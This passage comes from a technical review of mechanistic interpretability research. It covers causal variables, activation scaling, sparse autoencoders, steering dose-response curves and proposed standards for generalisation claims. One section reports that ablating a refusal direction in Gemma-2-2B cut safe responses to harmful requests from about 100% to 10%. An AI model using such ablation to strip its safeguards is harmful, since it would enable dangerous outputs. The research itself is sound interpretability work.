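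Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on unusual images, where the guarantee doesn't apply. On photographs chosen because image classifiers mislabel them, the full network was 7% accurate, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. The circuits preserve useful evidence for their class, but they are so much more accurate than the network that they don't faithfully describe how it handles those images. The test also gives each circuit only images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%.

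### Swapping one variable between prompts

Huang and colleagues used causal findings to predict whether a model's answer to a new prompt is correct. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks. For each task they took an algorithm from earlier research and located the activations that hold its intermediate values. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the algorithm, selecting changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

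| Task | First change (accuracy) | Second change (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: name the person mentioned once | Chinese names (98% to 83%) | new wording (98% to 71%) |
| Price tag: is a price between two bounds? | currency symbol (96% to 91%) | typos (96% to 80%) |
| City facts: name a city's country | prompt language (90% to 86%) | different examples (90% to 78%) |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions | option labels (65% to 60%) | a distracting extra option (65% to 55%) |
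| Harry Potter: withhold knowledge of the books, as instructed | longer passages (97% to 96%) | new wording (97% to 92%) |

They define these shifts relative to the task's mechanism, not to Llama's training data. Changing a currency symbol, for instance, does not change the price comparison.

In the price-tag task, the algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound (P), say $5, and below the upper bound (Q), say $10, and answers yes if both are true.

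| Price | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | true | true | yes |
| $12 | true | false | no |
| $3 | false | true | no |

An interchange intervention tests whether part of the activation holds Q. The researcher copies that part from one run into another and compares the new answer with the algorithm's prediction. If the part holds Q, copying it from the $12 run into the $7 run should change the answer from yes to no. Copying it from the $3 run into the $7 run should leave the answer at yes, because Q is true in both runs. If the part held the model's final answer instead, copying it from the $3 run would also change the answer to no.

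To find which part of the activation to swap, Huang and colleagues trained a set of directions in the activation space so that swaps gave the predicted answers as often as possible. A swap replaces the activation's components along these directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

### From swaps to predictions

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, applies these swaps to prompts whose correct answers are unknown. Suppose the model answers yes to a price-tag prompt with an unfamiliar currency symbol. If it followed the algorithm, P and Q should both be true. The method copies Q from this run into several familiar runs where the model correctly answered no because only Q was false. If the answers change to yes, the new run represents Q in the usual form. The method checks P in the same way, and it scores the model's answer as more likely to be correct the more often the swaps succeed.

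The second method, value probing, needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. It fits a linear classifier to read the variable's value and treats the classifier's confidence as the probability that the model's answer is correct. If the classifier assigns only a 55% probability to Q being true, the model may well be wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations outside the normal range could also produce low confidence. But when the variable has only two possible values, a linear classifier becomes more confident as an activation moves away from the decision boundary, so an abnormally large activation could produce very high confidence.

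They compared both methods with the model's confidence in its own output and with probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured performance with AUROC, the ranking measure used in the earlier experiments, on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

On familiar prompts, ordinary probes often matched or beat the causal methods. A probe at the end of the price-tag prompt scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency symbol changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. With Chinese names in the indirect-object task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, the model's confidence 0.767 and the probe 0.607.

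Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse, with an AUC-ROC of only 0.611 on the Chinese names. The attention patterns in the bracket models show that a predictor needn't be causal, but the causal variables were usually more robust in these tests.

The choice of variable explains part of the gain. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the causal variables instead of the end of the prompt, its score with Chinese names rose from 0.607 to 0.806. The remaining rise to 0.997 comes from using swaps. On the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variables were at the end of the prompt, so the two probes scored almost the same.

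The method requires a starting algorithm, and it works best when researchers know the task's mechanism well. MMLU questions range from law to algebra and share little except their format. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly better than the method did (0.810 against 0.785). Counterfactual simulation also takes more compute, because every prediction requires several extra runs of the model.

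A successful swap doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because a model can compute a clear but wrong value for Q. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

Even if the method predicted every error, P and Q might not be the only valid variables. Huang and colleagues noticed that Llama may skip the second check when the first one fails. A model that always checks both bounds and one that stops after a failed check would give the same answer to every prompt, and they would use the same variables whenever the answer is yes. Swaps can sometimes distinguish the two. If the model checks both bounds, copying Q from the $3 run into the $12 run should change the answer to yes, but if it stops after the first failure, the $3 run has no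 Q to copy.

Swaps don't rule out every alternative. The part of the activation that seems to hold Q might instead hold the upper bound minus the price, which is 3 for the $7 item and −2 for the $12 item. The answer depends only on whether this number is above zero, so both descriptions predict the same result whenever the whole part is swapped.

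## Scaling the activations inside a model

Activation patching uses values that the model has produced on some prompt. Researchers can also change an activation's size to try values that no prompt produces. They do this in three main ways. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a feature's direction is (1, 0), so the feature's value is 3.

- Multiplying the whole activation by 2 gives (6, 8).
- Steering by adding 3 × (1, 0), three times the feature's direction, gives (6, 4).
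- Changing the value of one SAE feature from 3 to 6, and leaving everything else alone, also gives (6, 4).

Multiplying the activation by 2, steering by adding 3 × (1, 0), and setting the SAE feature to 6 all double a feature value of 3, but only multiplication preserves the activation's direction. Steering and setting the feature give different results on other inputs. If the feature's value is 1, setting it to 6 adds 5 × (1, 0), while steering still adds 3 × (1, 0).

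### What normalisation removes

Most modern transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give the usual formula, called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, d is its number of dimensions, and ⊙ g multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Multiplying x by a positive c also multiplies ‖x‖ by c, so the two factors cancel and RMSNorm(cx) = RMSNorm(x). The next layer then receives the same input and computes the same output. If a researcher doubles an activation and finds that the next layer's attention pattern hasn't changed, the normalization guaranteed that result.

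The scaling still affects the model, because the residual stream itself stays scaled. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the next layer adds (4, −3). The sum is (7, 1), which points mostly along the first coordinate. If a researcher first multiplies the activation by 10, the layer still adds (4, −3), and the sum is (34, 37), which points almost equally along both coordinates.

Multiplying an activation x by c and then adding a layer's output f gives cx + f, which points in the same direction as x + f/c. So multiplying the activation by 10 has the same effect on later computation as dividing the contributions of all later layers by 10. With a large enough c, those layers contribute almost nothing, and the model's output depends only on how its final readout maps the scaled activation. If the model then fails, this may show only that it depends on its later layers.

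Naihin and Stambler also swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths, by a standard measure of divergence. This supports their view that direction matters far more than length, but a large gap was likely because swapping directions replaces all the content of an activation.

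Normalisation only removes scaling that affects every coordinate equally. Steering (3, 4) to (6, 4) changes the vector's direction, which can still affect the next layer after normalisation, and increases its length from 5 to about 7.2. Shrinking the steered vector back to length 5 gives about (4.2, 2.8). This leaves the next layer's normalised input the same, but gives later layers' outputs more weight in the sum. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes experiments that vary angle and length separately, partly to test whether length mainly affects the stability of the generated text.

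### When doubling switches features on

An SAE usually takes the residual stream before normalisation as its input, so scaling can change its feature values even when the next layer's input stays the same. For example, a feature's value might be ReLU(c·s + b), where s measures how well the original activation matches the feature, c is the scaling factor, and b is a learned bias of −0.8.

| Match s | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 2 |
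|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

Doubling the activation makes the feature with s = 1.0 six times as strong and switches on the feature with s = 0.5. A researcher who uses the number of active features to detect unusual inputs, as Suresh and colleagues did, could get a warning even though the next layer's input is unchanged.

A top-k SAE keeps only the k features with the highest scores. Without biases, multiplying the activation by c multiplies every score by c, so the SAE keeps the same features and their values grow in proportion. That result is also guaranteed by construction. With biases, the selection can change. Suppose k is 1, one feature has a score of 1.0 before a bias of −0.8 is added, and another has a score of 0.6 before a bias of −0.3 is added. At the original size their final scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the SAE keeps the second feature. After doubling the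 activation they are 1.2 and 0.9, so it keeps the first.

A large constant offset in the activations can have a similar effect to a bias. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a coordinate that is about 1,000 on every input while the others vary by about 1. A feature with an initial weight of 0.01 on that coordinate always gets +10 from it and is always active, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never activates, which makes it "dead". With identical settings, they found almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Subtracting the average activation beforehand reduced the share of AlphaFold3 features that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

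### Large activations and the features an SAE learns

Some language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the activation variance along one direction. They call the remaining variance "content variance".

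This makes the usual measure of reconstruction misleading. In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance. If an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 14% of the content variance, its total error is 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4%. It therefore explains 99.6% of the total variance, the figure Delisle and Tan report for GPT-2. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the content variance.

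The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's SAE features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

Suppose, for example, that the SAE has to reconstruct (12, 0), where the dominant direction is along the first coordinate. It could use one feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 12, or two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) at strength 10 each, whose second coordinates cancel. Removing one of the two features leaves (6, −8) or (6, 8), which adds an error of 8 to a coordinate that should be zero. Both features therefore look important, although their second coordinates serve only to cancel each other. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the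 part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

In the example, the single feature has a total strength of 12 and the pair has 20, so a penalty on total strength favours the single feature. Adding this penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across seeds from 6.4% to 94.9%. Training on activations without the dominant direction also made the top features much more stable in the affected models. But across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features recurred, so massive activations explain only part of why SAE features are not unique.

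A standard SAE encoder scores each feature in proportion to the length of the activation, but Naihin and Stambler make the score proportional to ‖x‖ᵃ, where a is learned during training. Setting a = 1 gives the standard dependence on length, and a = 0 removes it. In Qwen3-8B, the learned value was about 0.26, so doubling an activation multiplies the score by only 2^0.26, or about 1.2. In the earlier example, the feature with s = 0.5 would stay off after doubling, because 0.6 − 0.8 is negative.

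On eight text-classification tasks, the best single feature from one version of the new SAE averaged 81.3% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for the standard SAE. Many features that only the standard SAE had learned responded mainly to long activations. The standard SAE did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points, which Naihin and Stambler suggest could be because length carries information about sentiment. The small positive value of *a* is weak evidence that the model itself uses length, since the SAE also needs the length to reconstruct the activation at full size.

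*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies scaling at a model's readout, the final step that turns activations into scores for possible outputs. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error after the readout as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained on the output scores will therefore concentrate on the amplified direction.

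Undoing this scaling loses no information, but it can make SAEs better or worse at recovering the true factors. When Xiao and Wilson generated synthetic factors before the scaling, removing it raised the SAEs' recovery score from 0.50 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. When they generated the factors after the scaling, removing it lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. In a real model, nobody knows where the true factors lie, or whether a single true set exists, so researchers can't simply choose the scaling that recovers them.

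### Familiar features with new strengths

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and how strongly, rather than creating new ones. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction was only about 7% to 8% worse on chat models with chat data. On identical tokens where the base and chat activations pointed in noticeably different directions, many of the active features differed, but the SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well.

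They tested this on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They took the 64 features in the chat model that harmful requests activated most relative to harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the known refusal direction. Removing the combined direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. A direction built from the base model's top 64 features, only five of which were also in the chat model's set, reduced it only to about 70%.

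The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could include something new that the base model's SAE cannot represent. The comparison also used a newline token in the base model but the last token of the chat template in the chat model. This may account for some of the difference between the two sets. The intervention is good evidence that the selected directions affect refusal, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning added nothing else.

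### Dose-response curves for steering

A dose-response curve, an idea borrowed from pharmacology, shows how the effect of steering changes as the strength increases, which an experiment at a single strength can't show. The website Mechanistic Validity recommends testing at least five strengths and measuring side effects at each one. Its hypothetical example steers a model towards correct subject-verb agreement. One way to measure side effects is perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

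| Steering strength | Agreement accuracy | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 18.4 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 18.7 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 19.1 |
| 5 | 71.8% | 21.3 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 26.7 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 41.2 |

The effect becomes noticeable at a threshold of about 1. Half of the largest gain occurs between 1 and 2, and the curve levels off at about 5, where serious side effects also begin, according to the site. At 20, the model is worse at both tasks than at 10. A researcher who tested only 20 would still find a 6-point gain and could miss how much damage came with it.

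Tan and colleagues made an early study of such curves in 2024. They measured how the gap between the model's scores for positive and negative answers changed with steering strength, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026). *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) cites the 2024 study as evidence that the effects of steering vary substantially across prompts, concepts and models.

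Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the shape of the curves using a simplified model in which steering changes each token's score in proportion to the steering strength α. If a token starts with probability p and each unit of steering raises its score by m, its new probability is proportional to p·e^(αm). Suppose three tokens have m = 2, 1 and 0.

| Strength α | Token with m = 2 | Token with m = 1 | Token with m = 0 |
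|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Steering always raises the score of the middle token, but its probability falls once the first token starts to dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way as steering gets stronger. If the first two tokens both express the target concept, a strength of 3 makes the concept likely while leaving some variety. At a strength of 6, the model repeats one token almost every time. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so no single strength is always best. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and report that the results agree.

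Normalisation can also cause breakdown in real transformers, because it rescales the activation vector before the next layer receives it. Adding 100 × (1, 0) to (3, 4) gives (103, 4), which points almost exactly along the steering direction. At extreme strengths, the next layer therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the prompt was, and its response must level off. A plateau at these strengths is not evidence of a natural limit on the feature.

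### How far steering works in practice

Raw steering strengths are hard to compare across models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried strengths of up to 5,000 on Gemma but only 500 on Qwen, because Qwen's activations were smaller at the layer it steered. Researchers can instead report the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's usual length. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested shares from 0.05 to 0.5 while steering descriptions of the sea between calm and storm. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but higher strengths made the text less coherent. Steering from calm to storm was also easier than steering back, so the effect of a given strength in one direction doesn't predict its effect in the other.

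The strength at which steering breaks down can also depend on how researchers build the vector. In an experiment on a "vegan" persona, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept working better as strength increased, until quality collapsed.

Raj measured side effects most systematically, steering four chat models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that choice on new data. The sizes of the behavioural effects carried over well, but only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour test and the 1-point limit on the new data. With limits of 3 and 5 points, 72.7% and 76.8% passed.

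The low pass rate at the 1-point limit may partly reflect noise, because Raj requires the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes the answers to 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many improving as worsening. The average loss is zero, but the lower end of the interval is about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting fails. Some settings that passed still reduced abilities outside the three benchmarks, and the effects carried over unevenly to open-ended text.

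An average curve can also hide differences between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that steering may be unreliable because different inputs need different strengths. If each prompt's answer flips abruptly but at a different strength, the average can still rise smoothly.

### A smooth curve and a basic feature

A smooth dose-response curve shows that a direction influences the model's behaviour, but not that the direction represents a single feature. Suppose a model has separate directions for politeness and formality, and a researcher steers with their sum. As the steering strength rises, the text can become steadily more polite and more formal, just as it might if the model had a single feature for both.

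In the model used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, every steering direction produces smooth curves because probabilities change smoothly with the output scores. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly explains steering through an approximately linear readout, where the effect depends on how the added direction changes those scores. Two directions that change the scores in the same way would then produce the same curve, even if the model normally used only one of them.

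Researchers can check whether the choice of direction matters by adding a random direction of equal length. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotating within a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. Raj found that learned directions worked much better than random ones of the same length.

Random directions sometimes change behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a story-writing model towards or away from a category labelled SOCIAL. At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the SOCIAL rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The learned direction had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 23.7 and 33.9 points relative to the random one. Comparing the learned direction with no steering would have understated how much of the increase was due to the choice of direction. The study used only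 one random direction, and others might have had different effects.

Beating a random direction is also fairly easy, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction. It therefore barely moves the activation along the directions the model uses. Raj added two harder controls for this reason: directions computed from examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturb unrelated outputs by the same amount. The learned directions also did substantially better than these.

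Even a direction that passes such controls may combine several kinds of information. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with five random ones of equal length. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels but about zero when the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels should have made no difference if the direction represented only the answer's meaning, and should have changed the effect's sign if it represented only the label. The near-zero result suggests that the direction mixes the two, and that their effects cancel when the labels are reversed.

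### Activations the model never produces

Another problem with large interventions is that the model may process an artificial activation using parts that it never uses on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. They found that ordinary interventions, including patching and SAE reconstruction, also produce activations outside the model's natural distribution.

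Even combining two natural activations can produce one outside the natural distribution. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.4 from the origin.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layers ignore a direction, changing the activation along it has no effect on the output. Others make an experiment succeed for the wrong reason, which Grant and colleagues illustrate with a small network that detects class A. One of its neurons computes

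ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄),

and this is zero on every natural input. The researcher takes the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron's value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now answers A, as the researcher predicted, but only because of a neuron that never activates on real examples of A. For the network's other class B activation, the same addition succeeds through a normal neuron. The success rate is therefore 100%, even though one of the two successes says nothing about how the network normally recognises A.

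The added vector in this example is shorter than any of the natural activations, so avoiding large interventions isn't enough. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this on a larger scale by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off showed which successful interventions had relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of an activation's distance from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying those interventions, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones.

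One reply is that an unnatural activation can still be informative, depending on the claim. A claim that steering with a certain vector makes a model refuse doesn't depend on whether the model normally refuses in that way. Grant and colleagues accept that the harm from unnatural activations depends on the claim, and point out that a researcher may need an unnatural change to test whether the model ignores a direction. Similarly, changing only one of two features that always occur together can reveal whether they have separate effects, but it creates a combination that the model doesn't produce naturally.

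Hidden pathways may also be uncommon in practice. Liu and Chen reran successful interventions while keeping later neurons within their ranges on ordinary prompts with the same answer. This should remove much of the effect of any intervention that depends on unusual activity. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed such dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one type of intervention, a trained search that could not use the directions most likely to hold the real variable. The check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range but their combination is unusual, so the low rates for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out hidden pathways of that kind.

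The case for moderate, targeted interventions is therefore reasonable, but it needs evidence from later layers, where even a small change can cause unusual activity and a large one can have little effect.

### When size itself stores information

Researchers who steer models usually assume that a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of the same feature. Csordás and colleagues described a counterexample in 2024 in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a single internal state. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of tokens used a different order of magnitude, rather than a different direction, to store the token at each position.

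Suppose token A has direction (1, 0) and token B has direction (0, 1). A simplified network stores a two-token sequence by adding the first token's direction at full size and the second's at a tenth of that size.

| Sequence | Stored state |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The four states lie on a straight line. In the order of the table, their second tokens are A, B, A, B, so no linear probe can separate the states by second token. The state still contains the whole sequence, but a researcher who relied on linear probes might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the second token.

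Scaling the state in this network changes which position each token appears to have, not how strongly the network represents it. For example, multiplying the state for A, B by 10 turns (1, 0.1) into (10, 1). B is now at the size that normally marks the first token, and A is larger than any token the network stores. The lack of a smooth dose-response curve therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent, because the curve could be jagged or flat even when the network relies on the stored information.

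Such a code could survive RMSNorm in a transformer. RMSNorm removes the length of (1, 0.1) but keeps the 10-to-1 ratio between the coordinates, and that ratio distinguishes the first token from the second.

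## Standards for claiming that a finding generalises

Researchers have no common standard for deciding how broadly to describe a finding, such as a number direction found in one model on one set of prompts. Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) states that the field has grown without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. Several groups have proposed standards, but their requirements are quite different.

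### What papers disclose now

Lan and colleagues' main example is a conflict between two peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024. Both studied how small networks learn group operations, of which modular addition is a simple case, and reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Peer review didn't prevent this conflict, though one case doesn't tell us how common such conflicts are.

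*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) looked for a more general problem. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant pathway.

In a first audit, one person searched ten well-known papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them partially, and four didn't state any. Five papers used a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so with some caveats. The other two kept the validation score separate from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

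A second audit covered 30 papers with two coders. Again none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 relied on a validation score in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had a section on assumptions. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how much each paper disclosed. Lin and Liu treat this disagreement as further evidence of unclear reporting, but unclear coding rules could also have caused it.

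The first audit is better evidence, although it covers ten deliberately chosen papers and makes no claim that its rates hold for the whole field. Its results are consistent with Joshi and colleagues' audit of causal wording.

Unstated assumptions matter because some turn out to be false. Researchers working on SAEs often assumed that the dictionary recovers the model's own set of features. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known which conclusions to revise.

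Barez and colleagues add that papers often report selected examples from a narrow distribution and leave out failures. This is a particular problem for claims about generalisation, because if a paper mentions only the successes, a finding that held on three of ten new datasets looks the same as one that held on three of three.

### Checking every step of a description

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose the most exact requirements in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They treat an interpretation as a human-readable program, and divide both the program and the network into matching steps. The researcher also has to supply two translations, one from activations into the program's symbols and one back. The interpretation then has to satisfy four axioms.

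| | One step on its own | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The program's symbols match the network's internal state | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| The network's answer stays the same when the program takes over | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

Each axiom allows an error rate ε, and errors can accumulate across steps, so several steps need to be tested together. If a description has ten steps and each is wrong on a different 2% of inputs, every step looks accurate on its own, but the whole description can be wrong on 20%.

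Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be true, such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", which is true if B is true. Each formula had ten clauses like "(A or B)" and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 ways to assign true or false to the variables. They concluded that the first part of the network reads the clauses and the second part uses 34 neurons to test assignments. Their simple description of these neurons lists assignments and predicts that a neuron is active if any of them makes the formula true. Their more detailed description uses decision trees.

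| Test | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to match the neurons' states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the network's answer when it takes over | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A researcher who tested only the answers would have preferred the simple version, even though it describes what happens inside the network much less accurately.

The result also depended on activation size. To turn "this neuron is active" back into an activation, Palumbo and colleagues set the neuron to 2, well above their cut-off of 0.5 for calling it active. Without this boost, the simple version changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas and the detailed version on 24.9%. So describing the neurons as on or off leaves out something about their strength that affects the answer.

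The result for their second case, the rotation algorithm for modular addition, also depended on how they compared intermediate values. The algorithm passed when they treated values with the same effect on later steps as equal. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the description of the middle step failed on every input.

All four axioms refer to a chosen distribution of inputs, and Palumbo and colleagues tested new formulas of the same kind as those in training. With the axioms, a researcher can state precisely that a description holds on one distribution, but doesn't have to test it on another. A researcher would have to measure the error rates again on formulas with 15 clauses before claiming that the description fits them too. Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

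### Predictions, thresholds and rival readings

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud requires testing on a new distribution. The three stages are Predict, Intervene and Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it on models that played no part in the discovery. The researcher then runs interventions with controls and at several strengths. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim itself holds out of distribution, with all settings of the method frozen.

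Bugaud tested a registered prediction about a mechanism in small recurrent networks. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new models, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the registered thresholds, so the test is not easy to pass. But the method needs a population of models, so it doesn't suit a single large commercial model.

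The Mechanistic Validity project's *External Validity* has six criteria and sets numerical thresholds. The thresholds are the project's recommendations, and nobody enforces them.

- The intervention must change its target more than five times as much as a neighbouring component.
- The effect must grow steadily over at least five strengths.
- The effect on the task must be more than three times the effect on other tasks.
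- The mechanism must account for at least 70% of the behaviour on held-out prompts, and clearly beat random ablations of the same size.
- The effect must shrink by no more than 30% across two prompt variants, and appear in another model of the same family.
- The mechanism should also appear in a different family, by a matching rule that the researcher stated in advance.

By these criteria, the indirect-object circuit gets only partial credit for prompt variants, while induction heads do well across several families of models. The thresholds make claims easy to compare, but there is no obvious reason why a selectivity of 3.1 should pass and 2.9 should fail. Real mechanisms could also fail the second criterion, since responses to steering often rise and then fall. A finding could meet all six criteria without any test beyond the training range, such as on larger numbers or longer sequences.

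Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but they set no thresholds. They illustrate the last requirement with a model that translates English into Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron is active for all of them and makes the model choose the masculine "el". The neuron could represent "doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from a profession, or "male", which may be harmless. Both readings fit all the training data, so repeating the experiment on that data would not show which is right. Researchers could distinguish them by testing sentences about female doctors and male teachers.

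This is a recombination test. Longer sentences about more male doctors would also be out of distribution, but both readings would pass a test on them. A standard that asks only for "an out-of-distribution test" is therefore too vague, because it doesn't specify which rival reading the test must rule out. Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods, including probes and SAEs, currently meets all three requirements, though they did not measure this.

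Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. Authors would also list their assumptions in a numbered section and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what evidence would count against it. A paper could meet this disclosure standard without running any new experiment.

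| Proposal | New kinds of input | Interventions | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | not required | required | not required |
| Bugaud | required | required | required |
| *External Validity* | prompt variants | required | required |
| Lee and colleagues | inputs that separate rival readings | needed for causal claims | not specified |
| Lin and Liu | not required | not required | not required |

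Barez and colleagues also propose a framework, which covers causal effects, completeness, stability and usefulness to people. They ask for repeated runs with different seeds and paraphrased inputs, and comparisons with simple baselines such as random directions. Repeated runs give some evidence about whether a feature is unique, a question most of the other proposals barely address. Even perfect stability would not show that a feature is unique, because a method can make the same arbitrary choice every time.

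### A competition that scores predictions

A standard could also take the form of a shared test. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition based on olympiad mathematics problems. Participants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. For a geometry problem, the organisers can generate variants by changing a triangle's side lengths. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it gets most of the variants wrong.

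The competition scores predictions about unseen inputs by running submissions on the organisers' servers against 30 private problems. With at least eight models, this gives about 240 predictions. But the score is the share of correct predictions, so participants don't need to describe a mechanism. A classifier that finds an unexplained pattern in the activations could win, much as crude attention statistics did in the bracket models.

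In early trials on one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, against 50% for guessing. The uncertainties are about 8 and 10 points, so it isn't clear that either method is better. A high score in the competition would be good evidence that a model's internals carry information about its reliability. To test a description of the mechanism, the organisers would also have to ask which variants make the model fail and what wrong answers it gives.

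### From one model to another

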